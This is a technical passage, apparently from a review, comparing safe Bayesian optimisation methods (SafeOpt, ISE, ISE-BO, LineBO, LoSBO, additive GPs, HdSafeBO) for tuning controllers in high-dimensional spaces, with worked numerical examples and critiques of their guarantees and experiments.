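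Kirschner and colleagues show that this growth occurs even without a grid covering the whole space. Their method searches along one randomly chosen line at a time, and its general bound on the error after K lines shrinks as K^(−2/(m−1)). Here m is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function changes. Halving this part of the error takes twice as many lines if m is 3 and about 23 times as many if m is 10. They note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation cannot avoid exponential growth with m either, even if it searches only those m directions.

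A problem with many parameters can be easier than it looks. If a controller has ten gains but its score depends on only two combinations of them, the optimiser has far less to learn than if the score varied in all ten dimensions. A regular grid with 21 values per gain would still have 21¹⁰ candidates.

Fiedler and colleagues make the same distinction between computation and exploration. They say that modern Bayesian optimisation software can search for the next input in a moderately large number of dimensions, but that exploring the function remains difficult, especially if the model contains little prior knowledge.

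### What the guarantee covers on a grid

SafeOpt remains safe on a coarse grid because its safety proof depends on a valid L and the actual distance between two candidates, not on the grid spacing. By the same argument, the engineer can safely fly a setting between grid points after the run if it lies within the certified radius of a certified input and L is valid for the whole continuous range.

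SafeOpt guarantees near-optimality only relative to the best grid point it can reach. A better setting may lie between two grid points, or in a region that SafeOpt could reach only with a finer grid.

The true peak can lie between grid points, and the possible loss from missing it increases with dimension. In d dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is √d · Δ/2 from the nearest candidate, where Δ is the grid spacing. With Δ = 0.05 and a Lipschitz constant L = 10, the score at the nearest candidate could be up to 0.35 below the peak with two parameters and up to 0.79 below it with ten. The loss is usually smaller, because smooth functions are flat near their peaks.

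In the positioning experiment, the controller found on the grid had an average position error almost six times that of the controller found without a grid. Zagorowska and colleagues explain that better settings lay between the grid points. This is probably not the full explanation, because the run on the grid may have ended before it had explored enough. It stopped after 50 iterations, while the run without a grid needed 60 to reach its best result. The two final controllers were also far apart. One gain was 800 on the grid, the lowest value allowed, and 1,440 without it.

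Another problem is that the theoretical stopping time grows with the number of reachable candidates. If all 86 million candidates in the six-dimensional grid are reachable, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires at least 137 billion trials. Halving the grid spacing would multiply both the number of candidates and this minimum by about 55, even though the function would be the same. Much of this growth comes from counting grid points in the proof and is a poor measure of how hard the function is to learn.

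Sui and colleagues also describe a version of SafeOpt that certifies an input if either the Lipschitz rule or the GP's lower bound shows it to be safe. This version can expand the safe set faster and is less sensitive to L, but the bound on its stopping time depends on the total number of candidates on the grid, including those it cannot reach.

### Problems that are finite from the start

Some problems already have a finite list of candidates and need no grid. The film data in the 2015 experiments contained 1,682 films, each described by 20 numbers. A grid with only two values for each number would have had more than a million points, most of which would not correspond to any film. A computer can compare all pairs of real films in a few milliseconds, since there are only 2.8 million comparisons. The 126 electrode configurations in the rat experiments require about 16,000 comparisons.

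On a list of discrete options such as films, the guarantee of near-optimality refers to the options that exist. No better film lies between two others, so considering only the candidates loses nothing.

A high-dimensional function can also have few unknowns to learn. The linear kernel in the film test treats a user's rating as a weighted sum of the 20 numbers, so the algorithm had to learn only 20 weights, however many films were on the list. This depended on the linear model being accurate enough. A flexible kernel over 20 dimensions would have needed far more ratings.

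The distance between candidates can still stop the safe set from expanding. The Lipschitz rule cannot certify an untested film unless a certified film is similar enough to it. An engineer tuning a quadrotor can fill such a gap by adding a setting halfway between two others, but someone recommending films is limited to those that exist.

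## Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

In 2022, Bottero and colleagues compared StageOpt with an exploration rule called Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE). SafeOpt tests the expander or maximiser whose own score is most uncertain, whereas ISE tests the certified input whose measurement should remove the most doubt about whether some input, usually an uncertified one, is safe. ISE requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid.

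### Doubt about a single input

ISE certifies inputs with the GP rule already described and always keeps the seed in the safe set. It can apply this rule to any point in a continuous range, so it needs no list of candidates. From here on, h is 0.

For every input z, the GP also gives a probability that z is unsafe,

p(z) = Φ(−μ(z)/σ(z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. ISE treats "is z safe?" as a yes-or-no variable and measures the doubt about it by its entropy,

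H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when p is one half.

High entropy alone is a poor reason to choose a flight. Far from all the data, p is close to one half everywhere, but no flight the engineer can safely make would reveal anything about those settings. ISE therefore calculates how far the entropy at z should fall after a measurement at a certified input x:

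I(x; z) = H(z) − (average of H(z) after a reading at x).

The average weights each reading that the GP considers possible at x by its probability. This expected fall in entropy is the mutual information between the reading and whether z is safe.

### The closed formula and the joint search

The exact average has no closed formula. Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell curve that matches it closely,

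H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c r²), with r = μ(z)/σ(z) and c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

For example, if the prediction lies two standard deviations above the threshold, the exact entropy is 0.109 and the approximation gives 0.110. An error of this size can change which input ISE tests, but it cannot make an input count as safe.

Let q be the fraction of the variance at z that a measurement at x would remove:

q = σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + σₙ²) · ρ²(x, z).

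The first factor shows how much of the variation in a reading at x would come from f and how much from noise. The second is the squared correlation between f(x) and f(z) under the current GP. The expected fall in entropy is then

I(x; z) ≈ ln 2 · [exp(−c r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − aq)) · exp(−c r²/(1 − aq))], with a = 1 − 2c ≈ 0.082.

It increases with q and decreases as the prediction at z moves away from the threshold in either direction. ISE searches for the pair of x and z with the largest value, then measures x. The point x must be certified, but z can be anywhere, including at x.

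In the earlier example, one flight at the seed scored 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 2. The GP rule certifies inputs up to 0.66 length scales from the seed. The table shows what a second flight at the edge of that range should reveal about inputs on the same side of the seed.

| Distance of z from the seed, in length scales | Probability that z is unsafe | Entropy at z | Expected fall |
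|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 17% | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The flight at the edge lowers the entropy most at an input about 1.1 length scales away, which is uncertain but still strongly correlated with the edge. Another flight at the seed would lower the entropy by less than 0.001 at any input. ISE therefore explores the boundary without a separate definition of expanders.

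### When the widest interval is the wrong choice

Noise can differ between settings. A quadrotor's score may vary more from flight to flight with an aggressive controller than with a gentle one. Suppose two certified inputs, A and B, lie on opposite sides of the safe set. Each has an uncertified neighbour with a predicted score of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 with the certified input. The remaining numbers differ between A and B, and all the numbers are invented.

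| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Width of the interval at β = 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Noise variance | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of the neighbour's variance removed, q | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If both inputs are expanders, SafeOpt tests A, which has the wider interval. The noisy reading reduces σ at A only to 0.41, still more than at B, so SafeOpt would test A again in the next trial. ISE tests B, where one reading is as informative as ten readings with A's noise. If both inputs had a noise variance of 0.05, ISE would also choose A, with an expected fall of 0.19.

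An input with a wide interval can also be a poor choice if it is only weakly correlated with the doubtful inputs. Suppose a third input has the same σ as A and a noise variance of 0.05, but its predicted score is 1.5 and its correlation with the nearest doubtful input is only 0.3. Measuring it would lower the entropy at that doubtful input by 0.02. SafeOpt needs L to exclude such an input from the expanders, whereas ISE gives it a low value without using L.

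### The theorem of 2022

ISE has the same safety guarantee as the GP rule if β comes from a valid norm bound. The 2022 exploration theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. It assumes that the safe set stops growing from some trial onwards, and that predictions inside it stay between −M and M. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, the variance σ²(x) falls to ε or below at every certified input within a finite number of further trials.

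The proof relies on z being allowed to equal x, which means ISE can always measure the most uncertain certified input to learn about that input's own safety. The pair it chooses must offer at least as much information. Measuring an input whose score is already well known reveals little about any other input, so the chosen input must have a substantial variance. The total information that measurements can provide limits how many times ISE can choose such an input.

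The number of further trials is the smallest N for which

N / γ_N ≥ C / b(ε), with C = ln 2 / (σₙ² ln(1 + σₙ⁻²)) and

b(ε) = ln 2 · exp(−cM²/ε) · [1 − √(σₙ² / (σₙ² + 2cε))].

The exponential makes this number very large. With a noise variance of 0.01, M = 1 and a target standard deviation of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), the formula requires more than 10²² trials. It has to cover the case where the remaining uncertainty lies in a region whose predicted score is far above the threshold. A measurement there reveals almost nothing about safety, so ISE assigns it little value.

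The theorem guarantees that ISE will not permanently leave an uncertain part of the safe set unexplored if exploring it could expand the set. It does not show how large the safe set will become, or that it will ever stop growing.

### Adding the search for the best input

ISE maps the safe region but does not look for a high score. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, combined it with max-value entropy search (MES), an existing optimiser that chooses the measurement expected to reveal most about the highest value of f. The combined method, ISE-BO, models performance f and a safety function s, and measures both in every trial. It calculates two numbers for each certified input:

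- the expected information about whether some input z is safe, as in ISE
- the expected information about the best score that can be reached safely, as in MES.

ISE-BO computes the ISE and MES values for each input and tests the input whose larger value is highest. Like Safe-UCB, MES alone, restricted to the safe set, can get stuck because it neglects low-scoring inputs at the edge. ISE alone would keep measuring near the edge long after the engineer had found a good controller in the interior.

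Both numbers measure information, so ISE-BO does not have to compare an interval in newtons with one in degrees, but Bottero and colleagues warn that the comparison works best if f and s have the same scale. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats of information, while information about the best score has no upper limit because the score can take any value. With very precise measurements, the search for the best score could therefore take priority over expanding the safe set.

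The 2024 paper also describes ITL, an algorithm that Hübotter and colleagues developed independently in the same period. ITL chooses measurements from one set of inputs to learn the values of f on another set. If the first set contains the certified inputs and the second contains the possible maximisers, ITL becomes a method for safe Bayesian optimisation.

ITL measures information about the function's value at an input, whereas ISE measures information about whether the input is safe. For a single target z, the information about its value is −½ ln(1 − q), which does not depend on how close the prediction is to the threshold. In the first table, a flight at the edge would give 1.6 units about the value at distance 0.5 and 1.0 at distance 1.1, although the nearer input is almost certainly safe already. ITL therefore relies on a suitable choice of target set, while ISE gives little weight to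 any input whose safety status is already clear.

### Reachability without L

SafeOpt's reachable set contains the inputs that an algorithm could certify as safe using L after measuring f to within ε. ISE-BO certifies inputs from the GP, whose predictions depend on the measurements collected in a particular run. The 2024 paper removes this dependence by considering every possible data set.

It calls a GP well behaved if its confidence intervals contain the true safety function at every input and after every measurement in its data set. For a set S of inputs, the new one-step operator is

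R_ε(S) = all inputs certified by every well-behaved GP for which βσ(x) ≤ ε throughout S.

Applying R_ε repeatedly, starting from the seed, gives the reachable set, and the highest value of f in that set is the reachable safe optimum. An input belongs to the set only if every well-behaved GP with sufficiently precise estimates of f would certify it as safe.

This reachable set depends on β and the kernel, whereas SafeOpt's depends on L. In the earlier example of a seed with a true score of 0.5, raising β from 2 to 10 cut the GP rule's reach from 0.25 to 0.05 length scales. One application of R_ε cannot go farther, because the GPs that must agree a point is safe include one with data only at the seed. A larger, more cautious β can therefore shrink the set used as the benchmark in the theorem. Two methods that each find their own reachable optimum may end with very different controllers.

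The 2024 paper proves that, on a finite set of candidates, ISE alone certifies the entire reachable set within N_S · N_ε trials, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N_S is the number of truly safe candidates, and N_ε is the largest number of trials the safe set can go without growing before βσ is at most ε throughout it. A second theorem shows that, for a simplified version of ISE-BO, the standard deviation at the reachable optimum is at most ε after another N_ε trials.

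The algorithm runs without a grid, but these proofs need a finite list, as SafeOpt's does, and their trial count grows with the length of that list. A finite N_ε exists if β is constant, but the safety proof needs a β that grows with the information gain. For that case, the preprint supports the existence of N_ε only with a plotted example, and it labels its proofs "not polished" in their heading. In the journal version, which has the same title, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) claim that the rule can learn the reachable safe optimum to arbitrary precision.

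### What the experiments compared

The table lists the tests from 2022, which measured exploration, and those from 2024, which mostly measured optimisation. "SafeOpt without L" is the version that uses a hypothetical measurement to find expanders, and here it is used only for exploration. "Safe MES" is MES restricted to certified inputs.

| Test | Parameters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
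| 2022: random functions from a GP | 2 | StageOpt with L = 0, 1, 5 and higher; SafeOpt without L | At least as good as StageOpt with any L; similar to SafeOpt without L |
| 2022: falling exponential curve | 1 | StageOpt with several L | StageOpt slower if L was too high or too low |
| 2022: pendulum | 2 | None | Certified the full safe set |
| 2022: pole on a cart | 3 | StageOpt with several L | Similar |
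| 2022: function with three peaks | 5 | None | Safe set kept growing |
| 2022: several peaks, unequal noise | 9 and 10 | StageOpt; SafeOpt without L | ISE reached better inputs sooner |
| 2024: random functions, f also defines safety | 2 | SafeOpt with L = 0.01 and 1; MES; safe MES | Similar to SafeOpt and safe MES |
| 2024: random functions, separate f and s | 2 | The same | Similar to SafeOpt; safe MES much worse |
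| 2024: curve with a low stretch | 1 | SafeOpt with several L; MES; safe MES | SafeOpt slower if L was too high or too low |
| 2024: several peaks, unequal noise | 4 and 6 | SafeOpt; MES; safe MES | ISE-BO better than SafeOpt, which was better than safe MES |
| 2024: simulated Furuta pendulum | 2 | SafeOpt; MES; safe MES | Similar to SafeOpt; better than safe MES |

The 2024 paper also repeats the pendulum test for ISE. In its tests on random functions, SafeOpt certified inputs with the GP rule, as StageOpt did in 2022, so these comparisons test only how the methods choose trials.

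With equal noise, the new criterion had no clear advantage over a good version of SafeOpt. On the random functions used in 2022, even SafeOpt without L performed about as well as ISE. Each side of the range was 50 length scales long, so no method could cover more than a small part of it in 100 trials. In another test, with a length scale of 1.6, ISE and StageOpt's exploration eventually found the same safe set.

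The curve in the 2024 test shows how a badly chosen L can hinder SafeOpt's exploration. To the left of the seed at 0, the score rises to about 11. To the right, it first falls to about 0.7, then climbs to peaks of about 15 and 18. To reach those peaks, an algorithm must measure the low stretch precisely enough to keep the lower bound above zero. ISE-BO did this after examining the left side. Safe MES spent most of its trials on the left, and SafeOpt crossed the low stretch promptly only with a suitable L.

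ISE had its clearest advantage when the noise was unequal. The test functions had two equally high peaks on opposite sides of the seed, each six units away, with a noise variance of 0.05 on one side and 0.5 on the other. ISE could concentrate its measurements on the less noisy side, while the methods based on interval width measured both sides about equally often and stayed closer to the seed. These results are averages over 70 runs in nine and ten dimensions and 30 runs in four and six.

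However, the functions in the unequal-noise tests never fell below 0.2 and the safety threshold was zero, so every input was safe. The tests show that ISE expands its certified region faster under those conditions, but they could not have revealed an unsafe trial. ISE was also given the noise level on each side, which an engineer would have to measure or assume.

For its random test functions, the 2024 paper reports average violation rates of 0.001 for ISE-BO and SafeOpt, 0.004 for safe MES and 0.379 for unrestricted MES. It labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions. About half of each range should be unsafe under the GP prior, so 0.379 per cent would be a very low rate for an optimiser that ignores safety. If the figures are fractions, about one in a thousand of ISE-BO's trials was unsafe even though the GP model was correct.

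### Whether the method avoids extra hyperparameters

According to the 2022 paper, ISE requires no hyperparameters (settings the user must choose before an algorithm runs) beyond the GP model. The 2024 and 2026 abstracts are worded more cautiously, with ISE-BO needing no "additional explicit hyperparameters". Both statements are correct in that neither method needs L, but the GP model still contains the settings on which safety depends.

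The engineer still needs a kernel, a length scale, a prior variance, a noise level and β. Setting β requires the norm bound B, which Bottero and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to estimate. They say their own choice of β = 2 gives a guarantee for each iteration but not for the whole run. Their kernel settings also changed with the task, with length scales from 0.1 to 1.6 and prior variances from 1 to 150.

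ISE relies on the kernel more than the original SafeOpt does. The kernel determines which inputs ISE certifies as safe, which measurement seems informative and, in the later theory, what counts as reachable. A wrong length scale can cause errors in all three at once.

Suppose the engineer in the single-flight example enters a length scale four times too long. At a distance of two true length scales from the seed, the correct model gives a 42 per cent probability of being unsafe. The wrong model gives 0.3 per cent and certifies the setting as safe. It also reduces the entropy there from 0.68 to 0.02. Because an information criterion favours measurements that reduce the model's uncertainty, ISE gives little weight to checking this setting, even though it needs checking.

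Finding the next trial is also difficult. ISE has to choose x and z together, so tuning ten controller parameters means searching over 20 numbers, and the function being maximised can have many local peaks. Bottero and colleagues use gradient ascent from several starting points, with x confined to the safe set, but this is not guaranteed to find the best pair.

A poor search result wastes a flight but does not make it unsafe, provided the program checks the lower bound at x before flying. The exploration theorems, however, assume that the search finds the true maximum. In the tests with unequal noise and in the five-dimensional test, the researchers searched only along randomly chosen lines, following the method that Kirschner and colleagues developed for the free-electron laser. The number of lines and the number of starting points must also be set, but they affect how efficiently the program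 searches, not how it certifies inputs.

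## Searching continuous and high-dimensional spaces safely

ISE finds its next trial by numerical search instead of checking every point on a grid. Other methods search numerically for SafeOpt's expanders and maximisers, or confine the search to a line, to balls around earlier trials or to a few combinations of the parameters. These methods remove most of the computing time between flights, but a function of ten parameters still takes many flights to learn unless it has a simpler structure that the model can use.

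### Particle swarms

A particle swarm is a set of points that move through a continuous range in search of a high value. In each round, every particle updates its velocity v and then adds it to its position x:

new v = a·v + b·r₁·(own best − x) + c·r₂·(swarm's best − x).

The two "best" terms are the best positions that the particle and the whole swarm have found so far, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are settings. The computer does all of this without any flights.

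In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues used such swarms to choose SafeOpt's next trial (*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning*). A swarm of 50 particles that moves 100 times needs about 5,000 confidence intervals, compared with 86 million for the earlier six-parameter grid. According to Zagorowska and colleagues, the method still relies on the GP's confidence intervals but changes how it chooses trials to suit a swarm. It looks for expanders on the boundary of the safe set.

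Particle swarms are heuristic and need tuning to work well. As with ISE, a poor search can waste a flight, but the program won't test an uncertified input as long as it checks the lower confidence bound first. SafeOpt's exploration theorem no longer applies, because a swarm may miss the widest confidence interval.

### Optimisation problems in place of a grid

In their experiments with a positioning stage, Zagorowska and colleagues kept SafeOpt's definitions of expanders and maximisers and searched for both with a numerical solver. For a single score that has to stay above h, one trial works as follows:

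1. The solver finds the highest lower bound among all certified inputs.
2. It finds the widest interval among the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least that high. This gives the best maximiser.
3. It searches for a pair of inputs, a certified x and an uncertified x′, such that a pretended measurement at x would certify x′. This gives the best expander.
4. The algorithm tests whichever of the two has the wider interval.

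The third step is the hardest because there may be no such pair. The solver therefore maximises

q(x, x′) = w(x) − c · max(0, h − ℓₓ(x′)),

where w(x) is the width of the interval at x, ℓₓ(x′) is the lower bound at x′ after the pretended measurement, and c is a penalty that the engineer chooses. If the best pair still has a penalty, the algorithm concludes that it has found no expander and tests the maximiser.

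Suppose h is 0 and there are two pairs. One has a width of 2.0 but a lower bound of −0.3 at x′, so it is not a true expander. The other, a true expander, has a width of 1.2 and a lower bound of 0.1. With c = 10, their values are −1.0 and 1.2, and the solver picks the true expander. With c = 1, their values are 1.7 and 1.2, and the solver returns the false expander. The algorithm then rejects it and the true one goes unused, so a poor choice of c slows exploration.

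Zagorowska and colleagues use pattern search, a solver that compares points around its current position and can stop at a local peak, so its result depends on where it starts. They draw several hundred points at random, sort them into certified and uncertified, and pair each certified point with its nearest uncertified neighbour. The search for expanders then starts near the boundary of the safe set. In a simulation with three controller parameters, this reduced the total computing time from 27 seconds to between 2 and 4 seconds.

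The outcome also depended on the random points. Seven of the eight sampling schemes led to almost the same controller, with a cost of 5.7. The eighth stopped after two iterations and returned one of the initial safe settings, with a cost of 20. The share of the range that the GP certified as safe by the end varied from 0.3 to 76 per cent, although the simulated machine and the initial settings were the same each time. The largest share came from the run that stopped after two iterations. These percentages are based on the GP's predictions of safety, so a large value is not necessarily a good result.

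On the real positioning stage, the method's final controller had an average error about a quarter lower than GoOSE's and less than half that of the manufacturer's automatic tuner. GoOSE took 18 minutes, compared with 37 for the method, because it did not compute hypothetical measurements for expanders.

Zagorowska and colleagues write that their method preserves SafeOpt's safety properties because the definitions are unchanged. In the hardware experiment they set β to 3, on the grounds that values of 2 or more are often enough in practice. The safety claim therefore depends on a fixed β that was not calculated from a norm bound.

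### SafeOpt along one line at a time

LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues developed for the free-electron laser, turns a problem with many parameters into a series of problems with one. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the parameter space.
2. Draw a line in that direction through the best input found so far.
3. Run Bayesian optimisation along the line until it finds the best input there to within ε.
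4. Move to that input and choose a new direction.

SafeLineBO uses SafeOpt in the third step. A grid of 100 points along the line is enough whether the controller has two parameters or forty. A Lipschitz constant that holds over the whole range also holds on every line through it. So does a norm bound, because restricting a function to a line cannot increase its norm.

The GP can use the data from all lines. This speeds up learning and keeps the accepted risk under control, because a single δ covers the whole run when the confidence intervals hold everywhere and after every trial. Kirschner and colleagues also allow a separate model for each line. With an accepted risk of 1 per cent per line, the guarantee would then permit a total risk of up to 44 per cent over 44 lines.

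The direction can be random, or it can follow one parameter at a time, which worked well on several test functions. A third version estimates the direction in which the score improves fastest. It tests about as many small steps as there are parameters, then follows the gradient of the GP's prediction.

### How fast a line search converges

The general bound for random lines, described earlier, shrinks very slowly if the function varies in many directions. Kirschner and colleagues prove a much better rate near a peak. Suppose the curvature there lies between a and b in every direction, and the search stays in that region. After K random lines in d dimensions, the expected gap to the peak is at most

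(1 − a/(b·d))ᴷ · (initial gap) + ε·b·d/a.

The factor d appears because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared slope. The table shows how many lines are needed to reduce the first term to 1 per cent of the initial gap. The last column assumes ten trials per line, an invented figure.

| Parameters d | Curvature ratio b/a | Lines | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 44 | 440 |
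| 10 | 5 | 228 | 2,280 |
| 40 | 1 | 182 | 1,820 |

Searching more lines does not shrink the second term. With ten parameters and a curvature ratio of 5, this term is 50ε, so the search along each line has to be 50 times as accurate as the result the engineer wants. The bound is a worst case, but it grows polynomially with d rather than exponentially.

These results do not include a safety constraint. With one, SafeOpt's guarantee covers the trials along each line, but the lines may not reach the best input. Kirschner and colleagues note that a convex safe set avoids this problem, because the straight line between any two safe inputs stays inside the set. Their counterexample is a U-shaped safe set. Suppose the seed is at the tip of one arm, the best input is at the tip of the other, and the scores get worse towards the bottom. A line across the gap runs into unsafe inputs. A line down the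 arm stays safe for a while, but the algorithm finds nothing better there and returns to the seed. SafeOpt on a grid could follow the U around to the other tip, because it also measures low-scoring inputs at the edge of its safe set.

### What LineBO achieved, and at what cost

Kirschner and colleagues tested the safe version on functions with two, six and ten parameters, with 100 runs each. They compared it with SafeOpt on the two-parameter function and with the particle-swarm version on the others. It found clearly better inputs than both. The results depended strongly on the starting point, so they averaged over random starting points.

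The laser experiments used 5 to 40 parameters, and the safety constraint was a minimum pulse energy. The researchers also wanted to limit electron losses, which can make operation unsafe, but could not use the loss monitors at the time. The safe version kept the pulse energy above the minimum. After 600 steps (about 15 minutes), it reached a higher energy than experts had previously achieved with the help of another optimiser. The constraint also seemed to speed up the search by excluding poor settings.

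The paper's abstract says the method tuned up to 40 parameters while satisfying safety constraints. The only run with 40 parameters is captioned LineBO, not SafeLineBO, and the main text does not give the number of parameters in the run with the safety constraint. Fiedler and colleagues also list this work among the implementations that used a heuristic instead of a proven confidence multiplier, so the safety theorem did not cover the laser runs.

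Six hundred trials take little time on a laser that produces 25 pulses per second, but they would take ten hours on a quadrotor that needs one minute per flight. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) objects that line searches may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations before they perform well, which is often unrealistic on physical machines. The laser run and the convergence bound both support this objection.

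*BOIDS* (2024), a paper on high-dimensional optimisation without safety constraints, reports that LineBO is not competitive in practice with recent methods. It suggests that this is because random directions make no use of the data already collected and a single line contains few of the inputs worth testing. Its method instead learns the directions from the data. Better directions would also help a safe search, but SafeLineBO tries to avoid unsafe inputs, so it may never collect some of the results that an unconstrained optimiser can use to learn them.

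### Local searches inside certified balls

LoS-GP-UCB applies LoSBO's safety rule on a continuous range. As before, E is the largest possible noise. A reading y at an input z certifies a ball around z with radius

r = (y − E − h) / L.

After 100 trials there are at most 100 such balls plus the initial safe set, whatever the number of parameters. The algorithm does not need expanders or maximisers. It runs a local optimiser from several starting points in each ball to find the highest upper bound μ + βσ, then tests the best input found across all the balls. The searches in different balls are independent, so they can run in parallel with standard software.

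Fiedler and colleagues also tried choosing the input with the largest standard deviation, which is closer to SafeOpt, but choosing by the upper bound performed slightly better. If a local optimiser stops too early, it returns a less useful input, but that input is still in a certified ball, so LoSBO's safety guarantee still applies.

One of their test functions was exp(−4‖x‖²) with ten parameters, which has a single peak of height 1 at the origin. Its steepest slope is 1.72. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, E is 0.02, and a first reading at distance 0.48 from the peak gives 0.4. The certified radius is

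(0.4 − 0.02 − 0.2) / 1.72 = 0.10.

If the algorithm moves straight towards the peak and the readings contain no noise, the next score is 0.57 and the next radius is 0.20. The third radius is 0.39, more than the remaining distance of 0.17, so three steps are enough to reach the peak, even with ten parameters.

Finding the right direction is much harder. With two parameters, one direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the right one, but with ten parameters only about one in 3,500 does. The GP must estimate the direction from earlier readings, and its length scale and β determine how good the estimate is.

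The method resembles Safe-UCB, which could get stuck at a local optimum. Fiedler and colleagues therefore compared it with LoSBO on 100 one-parameter functions, with 1,000 runs on each. The method performed only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. They suspect that setting β to 2, which makes the intervals too narrow for these functions, helped the search move outwards.

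The tests with two, six and ten parameters compared the method only with random search from the same initial safe set. Each run lasted 100 trials and was repeated 100 times, and the results are plotted without numbers. The algorithm was given a Lipschitz constant L computed from the true function on a fine grid. The tests show that the calculation is feasible with ten parameters, but they give little evidence of how the method compares with other safe optimisers, and the method has no exploration theorem.

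### Functions that are sums of simpler ones

An additive model assumes that the score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one or two parameters:

f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The kernel is then also a sum, with one part for each term. In the earlier example with ten parameters and three nearly independent values for each, a general function has 59,049 values to learn. An additive function without pair terms has only 21 unknowns, one for the common level and two for each parameter. Including all 45 pair terms raises the total to 201.

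*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* applies such a model to both performance and safety, and combines it with a stagewise search like StageOpt's. The method is meant for machines with several controllers that must be tuned together. These machines have too many parameters for an ordinary kernel to learn in a few trials, but far fewer than the problems line searches were designed for. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) keeps only the model's most important terms.

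These savings depend on the model being right, and an additive kernel lets the GP rule certify large regions as safe from very little data. Suppose ten parameters each contribute a tenth of the prior variance, with no pair terms. One flight at the seed scores 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.01. Changing one parameter by many length scales leaves nine of the ten terms unchanged, so the correlation with the seed is 0.9. The GP predicts 1.34 with a standard deviation of 0.44. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.45, and the GP rule certifies every value of that parameter after a single flight.

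With an ordinary squared-exponential kernel, the GP rule reached only 0.66 length scales from the same flight. If one gain can destabilise the quadrotor on its own, the additive model is wrong in a way that can make unsafe gains appear safe. In this example, a larger β would help (at β = 10 the lower bound is −3.1), as would a valid Lipschitz constant.

Leaving terms out of the safety model carries a similar risk. If the model has no term for a parameter, its prediction and standard deviation are the same at every value of that parameter, so the program could change the parameter freely without the confidence interval ever widening. An engineer who selects terms for speed should therefore be more cautious with the safety model than with the performance model.

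An additive kernel alone does not remove the need for a grid. The prediction μ splits into one part per parameter, but the standard deviation does not, so a program cannot find the safe values of each parameter separately and still needs one of the search methods above.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that a simple model, a GP with a linear kernel, matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 dimensions and no safety constraints. They first transformed the inputs so that the search would not always run to the edge of the range. The experiments did not examine whether the model's lower bounds held at every input tested. Safe optimisation requires this, whereas ordinary optimisation can succeed if the model only indicates which inputs are likely to be better.

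### Compressing the parameters

HdSafeBO, by Wei and colleagues, searches a smaller space and translates each result back into the original parameters. It models performance and safety with separate GPs, and an input is safe if its safety value is at least zero. One trial works as follows:

1. An encoder converts all earlier inputs into points in the smaller space, and the GPs learn from those points.
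2. The algorithm draws a box, called a trust region, around the best safe input so far.
3. Within the box, it keeps the points where μ + βσ is at least zero for the safety function.
4. It draws a random function from the performance GP and picks the point where that function is highest.
5. A decoder converts this point into the original parameters, and the engineer tests them.

The box doubles in width after a set number of successes in a row and halves after a set number of failures. A trial counts as a success only if it is safe and better than the best so far.

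The third step uses the upper end of the interval where SafeOpt uses the lower end. HdSafeBO also has a different aim, which is for each trial to be safe with a probability of at least α. It therefore requires Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. For α = 0.3, β can be at most 0.52, so the algorithm may test inputs that it expects to be unsafe. The limit on β falls to 0 for α = 0.5 and to −2.33 for α = 0.99, where the upper bound becomes a lower one. Even then, 300 trials would include about three unsafe ones if every trial only just met the requirement.

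This guarantee also assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the GP. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected total amount by which the trials fall below the threshold, but they do not prove that the algorithm will find the best safe input.

### Whether the smaller space preserves distances

Safety in the smaller space carries over to the original one only if the encoder and decoder preserve distances, because the kernel calculates the similarity of two inputs from the distance between them. In some experiments, Wei and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the sampled inputs vary most and discards the others.

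Discarding directions can only shorten distances. Suppose two settings differ by one length scale in the retained directions and by two in the discarded ones. They are 2.24 length scales apart in the full space, so their correlation under a squared-exponential kernel is 0.08. In the reduced space they are 1 length scale apart and their correlation is 0.61. In the GP, a flight at one setting would therefore count as good evidence about the other. This does no harm if the discarded directions have no effect on safety, but PCA cannot establish that because it uses only the inputs, not the safety measurements.

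Wei and colleagues say that PCA is suitable if it keeps more components than the function has active directions. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the retained components must also span the active directions. They acknowledge that an imperfect representation could lead to unsafe trials, and advise checking how well the representation preserves distances before the first experiment.

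### Results in hundreds and thousands of dimensions

In the test with 1,000 inputs and 40 active directions, HdSafeBO reduced the inputs to 50 components. Each of the 100 runs used 500 samples, including 200 initial points. HdSafeBO found the best result, and 81 per cent of its samples were safe. The five other methods, some of which do not try to avoid unsafe trials, reached 77 or 78 per cent. HdSafeBO's unsafe rate of 19 per cent would be unacceptable for a quadrotor.

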